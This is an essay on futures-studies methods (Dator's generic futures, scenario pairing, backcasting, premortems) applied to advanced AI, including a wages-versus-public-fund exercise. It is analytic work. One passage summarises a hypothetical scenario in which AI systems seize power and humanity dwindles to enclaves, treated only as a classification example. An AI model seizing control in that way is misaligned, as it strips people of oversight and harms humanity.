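| Arms race: Multipolar world | Discipline | Rival powers force it on each other |
| Take-off: The cognitive revolution | Transformation | People end by choosing to slow down |
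| Take-off: Loss of control | Collapse | Only humanity declines |

Half of the endings in the set are continuation, and neither of the discipline endings is a good example of discipline. The five titles alone make the set seem to cover all four generic futures: two kinds of continuation, some discipline, a threatened collapse and a transformation.

The five continuation endings are mostly compatible with the Centre's claim that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because Dator's continuation allows for a great deal of disruption as long as growth and its institutions survive. In a teaching example, he classed a world ruled by transnational corporations, with a gigantic underclass, as continued growth. "Silicon blackmail" is a milder version of that world. "A bright winter" is harder to reconcile with the Centre's claim, since by 2029 people in that scenario increasingly see AI as "just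 another tool in society's toolkit".

"Licensed utopia" is the hardest of the five scenarios to classify. An international treaty caps the capability of AI models, inspectors audit the companies, and member nations share the revenue from a 25% tax on AI. These controls resemble those of a disciplined society, where growth must give way to something that people value more, but governments impose them so that growth can safely resume. World output eventually grows by 7% a year, and the treaty countries raise the cap.

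In "Multipolar world", growth does falter. The US and China let outside auditors into their data centres, governments restrict commercial AI so severely that markets crash, and many workers stop investing in their careers and spend more time with their families. This superficially resembles Dator's simpler life, but nobody chose it for its own sake, and both powers would abandon it if they dared.

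In the scenario "Loss of control", AI systems seize power and build a successor that spreads to hundreds of star systems, while the human population dwindles to 220 million in comfortable enclaves. This is a collapse for humans but a transformation for the successor. In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) raise this dependence on perspective as a general objection to sorting AI futures into Dator's classes. Rapid progress in AI may be growth to an engineer and collapse to someone watching the labour market. "Nothing is a collapse in itself", they write, and they suggest thinking of what 1945 meant to different groups around the world.

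The test does reveal a gap, because none of the ten endings shows a society that could have advanced AI but is content without it. The Diplomacy scenario comes closest, with a movement in which millions of "AI-refusers" hold technology-free gatherings and support businesses that guarantee human service. They influence politics but never govern. An eleventh ending could put them in office, and the discipline version of the baseline image is a rough sketch of what they might do.

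This gap probably comes from the choice of parameters. The original 25 included a public backlash, defined as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. The team dropped it from the core nine because it would affect events through other parameters, for example by making a treaty more likely. Dropping it was a reasonable way to keep the parameters independent, but none of the core nine now covers what people want.

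### Variants of the scheme

Clement Bezold of the Institute for Alternative Futures, which Dator co-founded, turned the four classes into "aspirational futures". A group writes a most likely future, which usually resembles continued growth, then a challenging one about what could go wrong, and then one or two visionary ones with different routes to success. This departs from Dator, who denies that any future is the most likely. The method should suit an organisation that has to choose a plan, and it makes people spend as much effort on success as on failure. But it also makes continuation the default again. The baseline image would become the "most likely" future, and a busy group might not examine it.

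Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, uses another adaptation. *Mapping Archetype Scenarios across the Three Horizons* (Hines, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) keeps continuation (as "baseline"), collapse and transformation, but replaces discipline with "new equilibrium". In a new equilibrium, something threatens the current system and its powerful members compromise to save as much of it as they can, as governments did when they bailed out the banks. Collapse is defined more mildly than in Dator's version, and a recession can count.

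The change makes the Centre's endings much easier to sort. "Decentralised mayhem", "Licensed utopia" and "Multipolar world" all become new equilibria. The baseline image, in which firms keep paying wages and the government adds a benefit so that the wage system can survive, also becomes a new equilibrium, a label that fits it better than "continuation". The drawback is that nobody has to imagine a society that has stopped wanting growth, which was the class the Centre had missed.

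Hines and colleagues also divide the future of a subject into three horizons: the next three to five years, a contested transition about ten years out, and whatever new system follows. They expected the baseline to dominate the first horizon, collapse or new equilibrium the second, and transformation the third. To test this, they found more than 100 old scenario sets, kept 78, and judged how each subject had developed. They report some support for the pattern.

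The support is weak because only 25 of the 78 sets had reached their end date, and members of the same team decided both which class a scenario belonged to and what had happened since. Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, the team judged that knowledge work has moved from "Virtual Teams Collaborating" in 2007 through a new equilibrium to a full transformation called "Personalized Professions", but people who do this work may disagree.

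The pattern suggests a benign reason why so much of the Centre's set is continuation. Six of the ten endings stop in 2028 or 2029, within the first horizon, whereas Dator's workshops look at least 20 years ahead. The pattern is less useful for judging when a transformation might come. Hines and colleagues find that subjects rarely pass through the three horizons quickly, but a technology that speeds up research is an obvious possible exception.

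Hines and colleagues briefly mention a third variant by Fergnani and Jackson (2019), who used quantitative text analysis to extract archetypes from documents about the future. In principle this improves on Dator's piles, because others can repeat the procedure on the same documents. But a person still has to decide what each cluster of words means, and the procedure can only find images that are already written down.

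### Whether four classes are enough

Dator called the four "mutually-exclusive" in his keynote, but his 2009 paper allows that some futures seem to overlap, and his own examples do. He wrote five futures, two of them variations on continued growth, for students at the International Space University in Strasbourg. In one of the growth futures, the US dominates the world by force, severely restricts individual rights and promotes a common set of values derived from the Bible. That future also contains a good deal of discipline, as he defines it. In another of the five, small self-sufficient communities form after a short dark age, so discipline follows collapse. The classes can therefore be successive periods in one history as well as alternative histories.

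There is also no good evidence that the four futures are exhaustive. The study of 78 scenario sets can't provide it, because Hines and colleagues excluded any set containing a scenario that fitted their classes poorly. Defining transformation as everything outside the other three classes would make the scheme exhaustive, but only by definition, and asking for a transformation scenario would then tell a writer only to avoid the other three. Dator's collection has a more basic limit, because images that people already hold can't include a future that nobody has thought of. Virmajoki and Laakkonen cite earlier work by Virmajoki arguing that truly transformative futures may be beyond what anyone can currently imagine.

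With advanced AI, "transformation" is already close to meaning "something else". Dator puts robotics, AI, genetic engineering, nanotechnology, space settlement and even teleportation in this class. In the other three versions of the baseline image, AI leaves the existing order mostly intact, breaks down, or is tightly restricted by law. Nearly every world that AI has deeply changed therefore falls under transformation, including a world where people own the machines and live on the proceeds, one where AI systems are citizens, and one where AI systems rule. The differences between these worlds would matter more to the people living in them than the difference between continuation and discipline.

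One remedy is to apply the four classes again within transformation. An economy run by AI could keep growing, collapse, accept limits or transform again. This also helps classify two of the awkward endings. "The cognitive revolution" ends with humanity, now rich, deciding to slow down and reflect on what kind of future is worth having, so it is discipline within a transformation. "Loss of control" is a human collapse within a transformation.

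According to FoAM's *Four Generic Futures*, a guide for practitioners, the facilitator also needs to guide a group carefully to avoid "unimaginative cliches". Dator prefers to do without facilitators because, in his experience, they tend to take over. FoAM and Dator may be describing different exercises. FoAM's participants write the four futures themselves from little more than the class names, and the word "collapse" will remind them of films, whereas Dator's participants receive a finished description, so any clichés come from the organisers. The empty offices and paper ledgers in the collapse version above are fairly standard, and answering the question about what most people do all day would improve it more than adding another disaster.

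### Scenarios of AI and scenarios of society

Virmajoki and Laakkonen mainly argue that scenarios of AI need to be paired with scenarios of society, because a technology's effects depend on the world it arrives in. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the US used the bomb in August 1945, at the end of a world war and just before a long rivalry between two blocs. If the physics had been ready in the early 1930s, during the Depression, with Germany about to rearm and Japan expanding in Asia, the same device would have had a different history, though nobody can say what would have followed.

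They therefore recommend writing two separate sets of scenarios, one about how AI develops and one about its context, which can be anything from the whole world to a small team, and then "injecting" each AI scenario into each context. In their worked example, the technology is software that finds connections between research fields, and the context is a university that either does or doesn't encourage work across disciplines. In a university that keeps its departments apart, even excellent software changes very little, which a forecast based only on the software would have missed.

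The Centre's scenarios show why this might be worth the effort. All five start from the same world in mid-2025 and branch according to how fast AI improves and who controls it. Other conditions vary somewhat, including a recession in one scenario and a war in another. But the team treated job losses as a consequence of AI, and no scenario begins with a society that has already changed for reasons unrelated to AI.

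The baseline image could use the same treatment. In a country that is ageing fast and short of workers, AI that does most office work fills jobs that employers cannot, and the benefit may be an ordinary pension. If the country instead has millions of unemployed graduates, the same AI takes the jobs they were hoping for, and the three-day office week becomes a privilege that people compete for. Dator's four classes could supply the social contexts. Combining them with five AI scenarios gives twenty combinations, including some that few people would think of unprompted, such as an AI take-off that begins in a country devoted to living simply.

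Keeping the two sets apart works best for a technology that at first changes little of the society it enters. Virmajoki and Laakkonen accept that AI and its context shape each other, but their method starts by describing each separately. This simplification is harmless for software in a university. But AI that can do most intellectual work would soon be helping to run the ministries, firms and newspapers that make up the context, so a society scenario written without it might be out of date within a few years of the injection.

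## Backcasting from a distant end state

In backcasting, people start from a fixed end state and work backwards to explain how the world got there. People in Dator's workshops also spend part of a day in a ready-made future, but nobody asks them how it came about.

### From energy forecasts to energy backcasts

The technique grew out of a dispute about American energy policy. In *Energy Strategy* (1976), the physicist Amory Lovins described two paths the United States could follow over the next fifty years. For the "hard path", he extrapolated the recent past by combining projections from government agencies and energy companies up to 2000 and extending them to 2025. On this path the country would have 450 to 800 nuclear reactors and 500 to 800 huge coal-fired power stations by 2000. It actually had just over 100 reactors that year. Forecasters had mostly taken growing demand for granted,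 and as late as 1972 some ignored both conservation and the effect of higher prices. Lovins borrowed the example of someone who can't keep a bath full because the hot water keeps running out, and who could buy either a bigger water heater or a plug.

The "soft path" started from long-term goals, chiefly efficient use of energy and renewable sources, and Lovins asked what the country would have to do to reach them. John Robinson, working in Canada, named this approach in *Energy backcasting* (1982) and credited Lovins with the idea, as Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014) recount in *Back to the Future*. Robinson's method was to set policy goals and then determine how to meet them. In *Futures under glass*, Robinson (1990) proposed backcasting for changes over 20 to 100 years, and by then researchers were applying it to sustainability in general. The baseline image is set in 2045, at the very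 short end of that range.

A backcaster asks how to reach a particular end state, usually a desirable one, whereas a forecaster asks what will happen and someone exploring scenarios asks what could happen. The end state can be unlikely, since the point of the backcast may be to make it more likely, but there is a serious objection if it is impossible or nobody could reach it in time.

### The steps

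Published procedures differ in number and order, but most include four tasks. Damsø and his co-authors carried them out for Zealand, a Danish region of 17 municipalities:

- Choose and specify an end state. By 2050 Zealand would use only renewable energy, all of it produced in the region.
- Check that the end state is consistent. Energy demand was 96 petajoules in 2008 and would reach 187 by 2050 if nobody intervened, but the region could produce only about 129 petajoules of renewable energy. The end state was therefore impossible without savings. Efficiency measures could cut demand to 75 petajoules, which left room for losses in converting one kind of energy to another.
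- Work back to prior conditions. In the 2050 system, gas made from biomass supplies transport, industry and power plants, so somebody has to build the gas plants and replace the vehicles first.
- Identify actions and obstacles. The region had little formal authority over energy, so the plan depended on municipalities, utilities and state agencies.

Damsø and colleagues set their goal before studying the present and filled in the goal's details afterwards, because it is hard to design an energy system without knowing what the existing one does. This order keeps the current trend from influencing the choice of goal, but planners can still use facts about the present to find out if the goal is impossible.

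Fixing the end state first also changes what needs explaining. Someone working forwards from today needs a reason for every departure from the present, and can stop at the first plausible result. Working backwards from a world without wages means explaining when wages ended and why they lasted as long as they did. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025), in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, add that backcasting is practical because possible futures multiply the further ahead one looks, and starting from a specific end leaves fewer paths to consider.

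Backcasting helps little if the end state is itself an extension of the present, because working back from it will only recover the trend. Zealand's end state departs from the trend in energy but keeps food production at current levels, which is reasonable in an energy plan but would be a large assumption in a scenario about advanced AI. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet advises officials to explore a range of futures in a separate exercise before they backcast, warning that the desired future may otherwise be a simple projection of today into tomorrow.

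### The baseline image with and without wages

The baseline image already describes an end state with wages, though it needs to be more definite about who earns them:

> In 2045 AI does most office work. Everyone who would once have had an office job supervises AI three days a week and lives mainly on the wages.

An equally fictional end state without wages might read:

> In 2045 almost nobody earns a wage. Every citizen has an equal share, which they cannot sell, in a public fund that owns part of the country's AI systems and other capital. The dividend pays for a comfortable life.

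Each end state needs a consistency check. Suppose a supervisor can check in one hour what an office worker used to produce in twenty. If everyone keeps a job but works three days instead of five, firms need twelve times as much office work (20 × 3/5) to keep them all busy. So either customers must want twelve times as many contracts, reports and insurance claims, or something must limit how much each supervisor may approve.

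For the end state without wages, suppose a comfortable life for everyone costs half of today's national income, and by 2045 nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. If the economy is still its current size, the fund would have to own half the capital. If the economy has grown fourfold, it needs only an eighth, provided rents and other prices don't rise with incomes.

Working back from these two worlds gives quite different histories:

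| Date | With wages | Without wages |
|---|---|---|
| 2045 | Supervising AI provides most household income | Dividends provide nearly all household income |
| About 2040 | The law limits how much AI work one person may approve, including work done abroad | Mortgages, pensions and health insurance no longer require a job |
| About 2035 | Courts hold a named person liable for an AI's mistakes, so firms will pay for a signature | The fund pays its first dividend, which is still too small to live on |
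| By 2030 | Firms keep hiring juniors, who would otherwise never learn to judge the work | Parliament creates the fund and begins to acquire shares in AI companies |
| Main obstacle | Countries without the limit sell cheaper services | The companies' owners resist, and shares soon become expensive |

The path with wages restricts how firms use AI. Somebody has to enforce the restrictions indefinitely, and firms gain more from evading them as AI improves. The path without wages changes who owns AI, and most of its difficulty comes early. Workers can press for a fund by threatening to strike, but only while employers still need them. A government that waits for mass unemployment before it acts, as the one in the original baseline image may well have done, could find that it can no longer acquire shares and that nobody fears a strike.

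These deadlines are the most useful result of the exercise, and forecasting job losses and then adding a benefit might not have revealed them. The path with wages is much less surprising, since professional licensing, legal liability and training for juniors already exist, and a policy institute could have recommended them without imagining 2045. The end state without wages is also fairly familiar, as it still has citizens, shares and a parliament.

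Some actions make sense for both end states. One is providing an income to people who lose their jobs in the 2030s. They will need one whether or not wages eventually disappear. Another is finding out who runs the AI systems, because a government needs to know this to limit AI work or to buy into AI companies. A group that can't agree on an ideal world might still agree on these actions.

### The RAND and Long Run Institute workshop

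Lempert and colleagues defend backcasting from utopias on similar grounds. They argue that people will disagree about the ideal future but may find near-term policies that suit many versions of it. In Washington on 12 June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute tried the technique on AI, and published the proceedings in April 2025. The organisers worried that AI could change society more than participants could imagine, so they added history to the exercise. The present often differs greatly from the past, which makes it easier to believe that the future could differ as much from the present.

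The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, policy experts, executive branch staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most had some connection with RAND or the Long Run Institute. They had no shared vision of a good future with AI and no time to write one, so the organisers supplied two scenarios of 2045.

"Rising Choir" came from a contest run by Existential Hope, a programme of the non-profit Foresight Institute. In this scenario, people own an average of two humanoid robots each, the robots do over 95% of daily tasks, and an AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. collects the opinions of billions of people so that they can govern themselves directly. The world economy has grown twentyfold, or about 16% a year for twenty years. RAND staff wrote "The Singularis" as a less decentralised alternative, in which AI-enhanced and unenhanced humans live in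 harmony and give ten hours a week to community projects. Both worlds have a universal basic income, though the example citizen in "Rising Choir", Sofía, still has a job fine-tuning household robots.

The event lasted seven hours. Each scenario went to one group, whose members had to imagine that they had written a bestseller in 2045 about how AI, to the surprise of people in 2025, had enabled human flourishing. The organisers asked them three main questions:

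- What were the key actions between 2025 and 2030?
- How did later events play out?
- Which surprises helped or hindered?

After an hour, a professional journalist interviewed a member of each group as if they were the book's author. Over lunch, staff from the Long Run Institute presented three case studies from the 19th and early 20th centuries, on technologies that displaced workers, booms and crashes around inventions such as electricity, and monopolies and trusts. The groups then revised their histories.

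In the morning, the Rising Choir group mostly disputed its scenario. Participants doubted that a decentralised project could produce V.O.I.C.E., that countries with different laws would share it, and that AI would raise productivity as much as the scenario described. The Singularis group did work out a path, in which patients with chronic diseases would demand AI-based treatments, regulators would approve them, and the treatments would gradually become enhancements. Its members also questioned the ten-hour week, because some people get satisfaction and status from work.

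In the afternoon, the Rising Choir group discussed whether 20th-century institutions would need rebuilding and imagined a political or economic shock that would turn people against central authority. It concluded that AI would be less transformational than some people expect. The Singularis group discussed regulation, including governments' lack of technical expertise and the danger that large companies would use licensing to keep out competitors. In the closing session, participants expected economic power to become more concentrated. They discussed treating AI services as public utilities, new approaches to antitrust, and more international cooperation.

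Lempert and colleagues think the case studies broadened the discussion. They may be right, but the workshop had no comparison group, and its organisers didn't design it to measure the benefit of history, let alone of backcasting. A second hour on the same scenario might have broadened the discussion anyway. Participants had also received a 30-page description of the case studies before the event, so the morning session was not really free of history. The concerns about monopolies and utilities closely follow the case study on trusts, which suggests that the history may have steered participants towards particular topics as well as broadening the discussion. A group could also have reached most of the policy conclusions by discussing the technology companies of 2024, without either vision of 2045.

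The organisers drew four lessons for future workshops. Participants should write their own scenarios, even if this takes a second day. The scenarios should be more detailed and draw on more data. The group should be more varied and include ordinary citizens and people from marginalised communities. Organisers should also evaluate the effect of the historical case studies, for example by surveying participants before and after, analysing what they say, and comparing workshops with and without the case studies. The first lesson probably matters most for backcasting. An earlier RAND exercise on ending road deaths had recruited people who already shared the goal, whereas participants in Washington spent much of the morning discussing whether the supplied worlds were believable.

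### Writing a history to a given outcome

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, had already tried a related design with many more people. In 2022, it announced a contest for visions of a good future with AGI, with prizes of up to $100,000. Jackson Wagner, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, counts about 150 entries and 20 finalists.

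The rules of the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding Competition* fixed much of the outcome. The year is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years. The US, the EU and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, there has been no major war or other global catastrophe, and the future looks bright. Entrants had to supply a timeline from 2022 with at least two events for each year. *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a notice from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where some of the second-prize team worked, reports that the team also had to write day-in-the-life stories set in its world and answer questions about it.

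The contest follows the logic of backcasting because the outcome is fixed first and the history has to lead to it. But entrants could write the timeline forwards, and the rules carried some of the present into 2045 by naming the same three powers. The rules still allowed major changes. "Core Central", a joint second-place entry that the Future of Life Institute discussed on its podcast, puts one central AGI system in charge of governance and eventually moves beyond nation states. It therefore differs from the baseline image in a way that many scenarios don't. The organisers had no entries written without a fixed outcome to compare it with.

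In 2025, Existential Hope followed up with two longer scenarios, called AI Pathways. The Foresight Institute chose futures that people often mention but rarely describe in detail. In "Tool AI", society gets many of the benefits of AGI from powerful systems that assist people and have little ability to act on their own. In "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, many groups develop technology from the bottom up and prioritise defence. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios, drawing on interviews and comments from 26 named contributors, and set out timelines, enabling conditions and trade-offs. Tool AI is a particularly useful end state because it challenges an assumption behind both RAND's Singularis and the baseline image, that more capable AI will take over more of the decisions or the work.

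Such attention to the path seems unusual. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, groups existing proposals into five clusters, including societies where different ways of life coexist and bargains that guarantee humanity a part of the universe. Most of these proposals describe a stable world and skip the dangerous period before it, when AI is advancing quickly and nobody has settled who will hold power. Backcasting is an obvious way to fill that gap, and the survey recommends reasoning backwards from good outcomes. It also finds that tools for better reasoning, negotiation and coordination would help in nearly every vision, much as the two histories of the baseline image share a few early actions.

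### Whose ends, and which path

People in the present judge which end states are desirable. Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026) favour backcasting but acknowledge in *Walking together by asking questions* that its visions can be wishful thinking or carry problematic assumptions from the present. They also cite a critic who finds that many applications of backcasting leave dominant structures unquestioned. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that utopias often look dystopian later, which gives some reason to worry about new visions.

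One reply is to backcast from principles instead of a detailed picture. Saglietti and colleagues give the example of an energy project, which should aim for "no fossil carbon emissions" rather than a switch from oil to biofuels, which is only one means to that end. For the baseline image, the end would be that everyone can live decently and has some standing in society. Wages and a public fund are both means to this. The survey of positive visions similarly distinguishes visions that describe a destination from those that describe conditions or processes likely to produce good outcomes.

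Principles still reflect present values, and a technique for reaching desirable futures can hardly work without some values. But principles separate those values from the institutions that happen to serve them now, which matters more for imagining futures unlike the present. The drawback is that principles are vague. A group can't check whether a decent life for everyone is affordable until it has specified who owns what, so it will need several concrete end states under the same principle.

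The other objection is that a clever group can invent a path to any end. An entrant to the worldbuilding contest came close to admitting this on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. The entrant called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop as fast as it does in their own story and still be handled carefully enough for humanity to survive. A smooth history also hides how much has to go right. The chances multiply, as they did for the ten features of the baseline image, so a path of six steps with a 70% chance each has about a 12% chance overall. Explaining an outcome as though it had already happened may make that low chance harder to notice.

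Defenders answer that a backcast is meant to compare what different ends would require, not to serve as a blueprint. This is fair, but it works only if the steps really are requirements. In Zealand, saving energy was necessary because 129 petajoules of supply could not meet 187 petajoules of demand. Most events in a worldbuilding timeline are replaceable. In the history of the baseline image with wages, a union agreement could replace the court rulings on liability and create the same demand for human signatures. In the history without wages, however, the fund must own enough capital before wages disappear, or people will have nothing to live on. A group can sort its own steps by asking whether the end state could still have come about without each one.

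Testing the same end state in several settings also helps, as Virmajoki and Laakkonen recommend for AI scenarios, because a public fund might work in a booming country and fail in one at war. Kok et al. (2011) note that researchers have often combined backcasting with exploratory scenarios, which describe what could happen whether or not anyone wants it. The Foresight Institute checked its two pathways more directly by turning key milestones into questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Forecasters can then judge an early step without believing in the end state, and events will eventually show whether that step happened.

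## Premortems and explaining a failure in advance

Backcasting usually starts from an outcome that people want. A premortem starts from one they want to avoid, the failure of their own plan. Its inventor, the psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, thinks that many projects fail because people with reservations keep quiet during planning. His procedure takes five steps:

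1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone works alone, writing down every reason they can think of, especially the ones they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the team keeps going round until it has recorded them all.
5. Afterwards, the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

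The announcement makes criticism part of the job, so finding a fault is no longer disloyal. Having people write separately also stops the first speaker from deciding what everyone else thinks about.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was about to supply algorithms to military planners. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. In another session, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed, in the imagined future, because interest waned when the chief executive retired. McDermott (2023), who attended one of Klein's sessions as a new graduate, has forgotten the details of the project but remembers that the exercise got everyone talking.

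In the laptop case, people in the room already knew about the problem and the solution. A premortem is clearly a good way to collect such knowledge, but it is less obvious that one helps with 2045, which nobody in the room knows anything about.

### Certainty and looking back

The thinking behind a premortem is called prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as though it had already happened. It has two ingredients, the certainty that the event happened and a viewpoint after it, and a leader could use either without the other:

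| | Failure is certain | Failure is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Looking ahead | "This plan will fail. Why?" | "This plan may fail. Why?" |
| Looking back | "This plan failed. Why?" | "The plan is over and may have failed. Why might it have?" |

An ordinary risk review uses the question at the top right, while a premortem uses the one at the bottom left. If a premortem does better, the comparison can't show which difference between the questions was responsible.

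Treating the failure as certain is useful because nobody can avoid the question by replying that failure is unlikely. The case for looking back on it is weaker. *Prototypical prospection* (2012) proposes that people imagine future events as more typical of their kind than past events, partly because real history constrains how they picture the past. Looking back might therefore produce more specific reasons, though this advantage may disappear when the failure is invented and has no real history. For *Temporal Perspective and Attributions*, researchers had participants picture a success or a failure, either their own or somebody else's, that was already over, was happening now or was still to come. They concluded that the passage of time changes how stable people think the causes are. Looking back may therefore affect what kind of reasons people give, whether or not it affects how many.

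### Whether people find more problems, and real ones

Klein supports the premortem with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, writing that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". This often-repeated claim misstates the result. Collins points out in *The premortem* that participants who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than those who considered that it might occur. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones could have been important or worthless.

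A later experiment, which Collins describes in some detail, did look at quality. *How to Catch a Black Swan* argues that quantitative analysis of past projects cannot identify "black swans", risks that are unprecedented, hard to predict and potentially catastrophic, and that teams leave unidentified risks unmanaged. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) therefore compared premortems with brainstorming. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in one of the techniques. All the teams worked on the same real but disguised problem, in which a torpedo that had always exploded on contact was to get a fuse that worked at a distance. They had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to the plan.

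Senior faculty then scored the results without knowing which technique a team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they recommended better changes. They were also better at identifying the black swans that had struck the historical project and its managers had missed.

This is the best evidence for the technique, because the researchers could compare the teams' answers with what actually happened. But it covers only one historical case and, given the size of the teams, no more than about 25 teams. A team with a longer list is also more likely to find the real black swans, unless false alarms count against it. A project manager may not mind a few false alarms, but someone who wants to know what 2045 will be like can't tell them from the real risks.

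Practitioners also rate premortems highly. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and judged them very effective at drawing out risks. However, EFCOG had picked the technique for review because the site already credited it with greatly improving risk identification.

Teams don't always act on the problems they identify in a premortem. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, who held premortems early in a year-long project to make a video game. On average, each team came up with 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and almost as many remedies. One common reason was that the game was too complex, with too many levels or branching storylines, but surprisingly few teams then simplified their game. Listing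 an objection may make people feel that they have dealt with it, although the study had no comparison group and can't show this.

### Whether confidence becomes more accurate

Most experiments on premortems measure confidence, which is also a common measure in research on scenario planning. Confidence is quick to measure, and people are often overconfident about their plans. But a technique that lowers everyone's confidence will reduce accuracy among people whose plans were going to work.

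Collins reports that Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students judge a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The students worked under five conditions, including a premortem, listing pros and cons, and listing only cons. The premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then wrote solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. The researchers attribute the drop to treating failure as certain and focusing on the reasons for it. They had no outcome to compare the ratings with, so it is unclear whether the premortem made the students more realistic or too pessimistic.

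*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) helped to isolate what lowers confidence by adding a group that imagined success. The study gave 53 students a university's plan for dealing with a security breach, in which everyone had five days to change their email password. One group imagined that the plan had failed completely, another that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Both imagined outcomes were certain and in the past, but only imagining failure changed confidence compared with the control group, lowering it by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. So certainty and hindsight don't lower confidence unless people are explaining a failure.

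The same result is mildly reassuring about backcasting, which also has people explain an imagined success. If explaining a success made it seem more likely, the second group should have become more confident than the control group, but it didn't detectably do so. With fewer than 20 students per group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A second experiment by Keysor and colleagues has the same problem. It compared 43 students who held premortems either alone or in groups, and found no significant difference in confidence.

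*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. Participants predicted basketball playoff or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or predicted how many anagrams they would solve. Depending on the study and the group, they then explained an imagined failure, an imagined success (a "preparade"), or an outcome the researchers left open (a "preflection"), or explained nothing.

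The premortem again lowered confidence, especially compared with the preparade. It also made people more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, which limits how useful lower confidence can be. Participants then had a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing research or updating a prediction, but the premortem made no difference to whether they did. This fits well with the game developers who kept their levels.

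People don't always give external reasons, however. The game developers mostly named their own design work and communication, plausibly because a team building a game controls most of what could go wrong, whereas nobody betting on basketball controls the players. Which reasons are useful also depends on the premortem's purpose. Somebody with a health goal would do better to think about their own habits, but a group writing about 2045 wants to hear about events that none of its members control.

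### Listing reasons without declaring a failure

Some researchers have tested a simpler exercise, asking people why they *might* fail. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, did this with 481 American lawyers who each had a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer stated a minimum goal for the case and the probability of achieving it. The researchers then tracked the outcomes, so this study, unlike most of the others, directly measures the effect on accuracy.

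In one study, 212 lawyers were asked for reasons they might fail to achieve their goals in a case before they estimated their probability of success. Another 269 gave estimates without first being asked for reasons. Thinking about failure didn't reduce the lawyers' confidence, which averaged 64.3% in both groups. They were overconfident, since they achieved their goals in only about 57% of cases. Among those who put their chances above 60%, average confidence was about 76% with or without reasons, and both groups were clearly too confident.

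There was one apparent exception. Among lawyers who put their chances of success below 45%, those who hadn't first listed reasons were too pessimistic, while those who had were well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities roughly matched how often they succeeded. But listing reasons can hardly have improved their estimates, because the two groups gave almost the same probabilities, 26.4% and 27.8% on average. The groups differed in how often they succeeded, and with only 38 lawyers in one and 27 in the other, that could easily be luck.

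The reasons were mostly about other people and circumstances. Among the first reasons lawyers gave, 37.5% concerned the facts of the case and 24.8% the judge or jury. Only 3.2% concerned the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers on either side. Eighteen lawyers in the first group declined to give a reason. Declining would have been harder in a premortem, because the leader would have told them that they had already lost. The result is therefore evidence against listing possible reasons for failure, but much weaker evidence against premortems.

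Asking for a long list may backfire. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had 227 students think about an exam. Four weeks beforehand, students who listed nothing rated their likelihood of success at 8.2 on an 11-point scale, and students who listed three ways to do badly rated it at 6.9. A few minutes before the exam, students who listed nothing rated it at 7.0, but those asked for twelve ways to do badly rated it at 8.0. Their explanation is that people notice how hard it is to think of twelve ways to fail and conclude that failure is unlikely. If they are right, Klein's instruction to write down *every* reason is risky, though allowing only a few minutes for it helps.

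In *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) tried and failed to repeat the finding that listing reasons for doing badly reduces students' overconfidence and helps them predict when they will finish a task. They recommend treating the original conclusions with caution until others have tried to repeat them. The original study divided its students among fifteen groups of about 15, which makes the averages unreliable. A facilitator has no good evidence for asking for three reasons instead of twelve.

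These participants all judged a plan, a goal or a forecast, and none described a society. In *InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), language models list possible harms and analyse their consequences before they answer, which made their responses safer on several benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure whether models recognise or avoid harmful behaviour, so the results are not evidence that the same step would make a scenario more novel or accurate.

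### A premortem on the baseline image

A standard premortem needs a plan, and the baseline image implies one. Suppose that officials in a finance ministry are considering this fictional proposal:

> By 2045 AI will do most office work. The government will tax the firms that use it and fund a benefit for everyone.

The leader announces that it is now 2045 and the plan has failed spectacularly. The officials might write:

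- Firms moved their profits to countries with lower taxes.
- Large firms split into small ones that fell below the tax threshold.
- Parliament fixed the benefit in cash, and rising rents absorbed most of it.
- The minister who championed the benefit retired, and the next one let it shrink.

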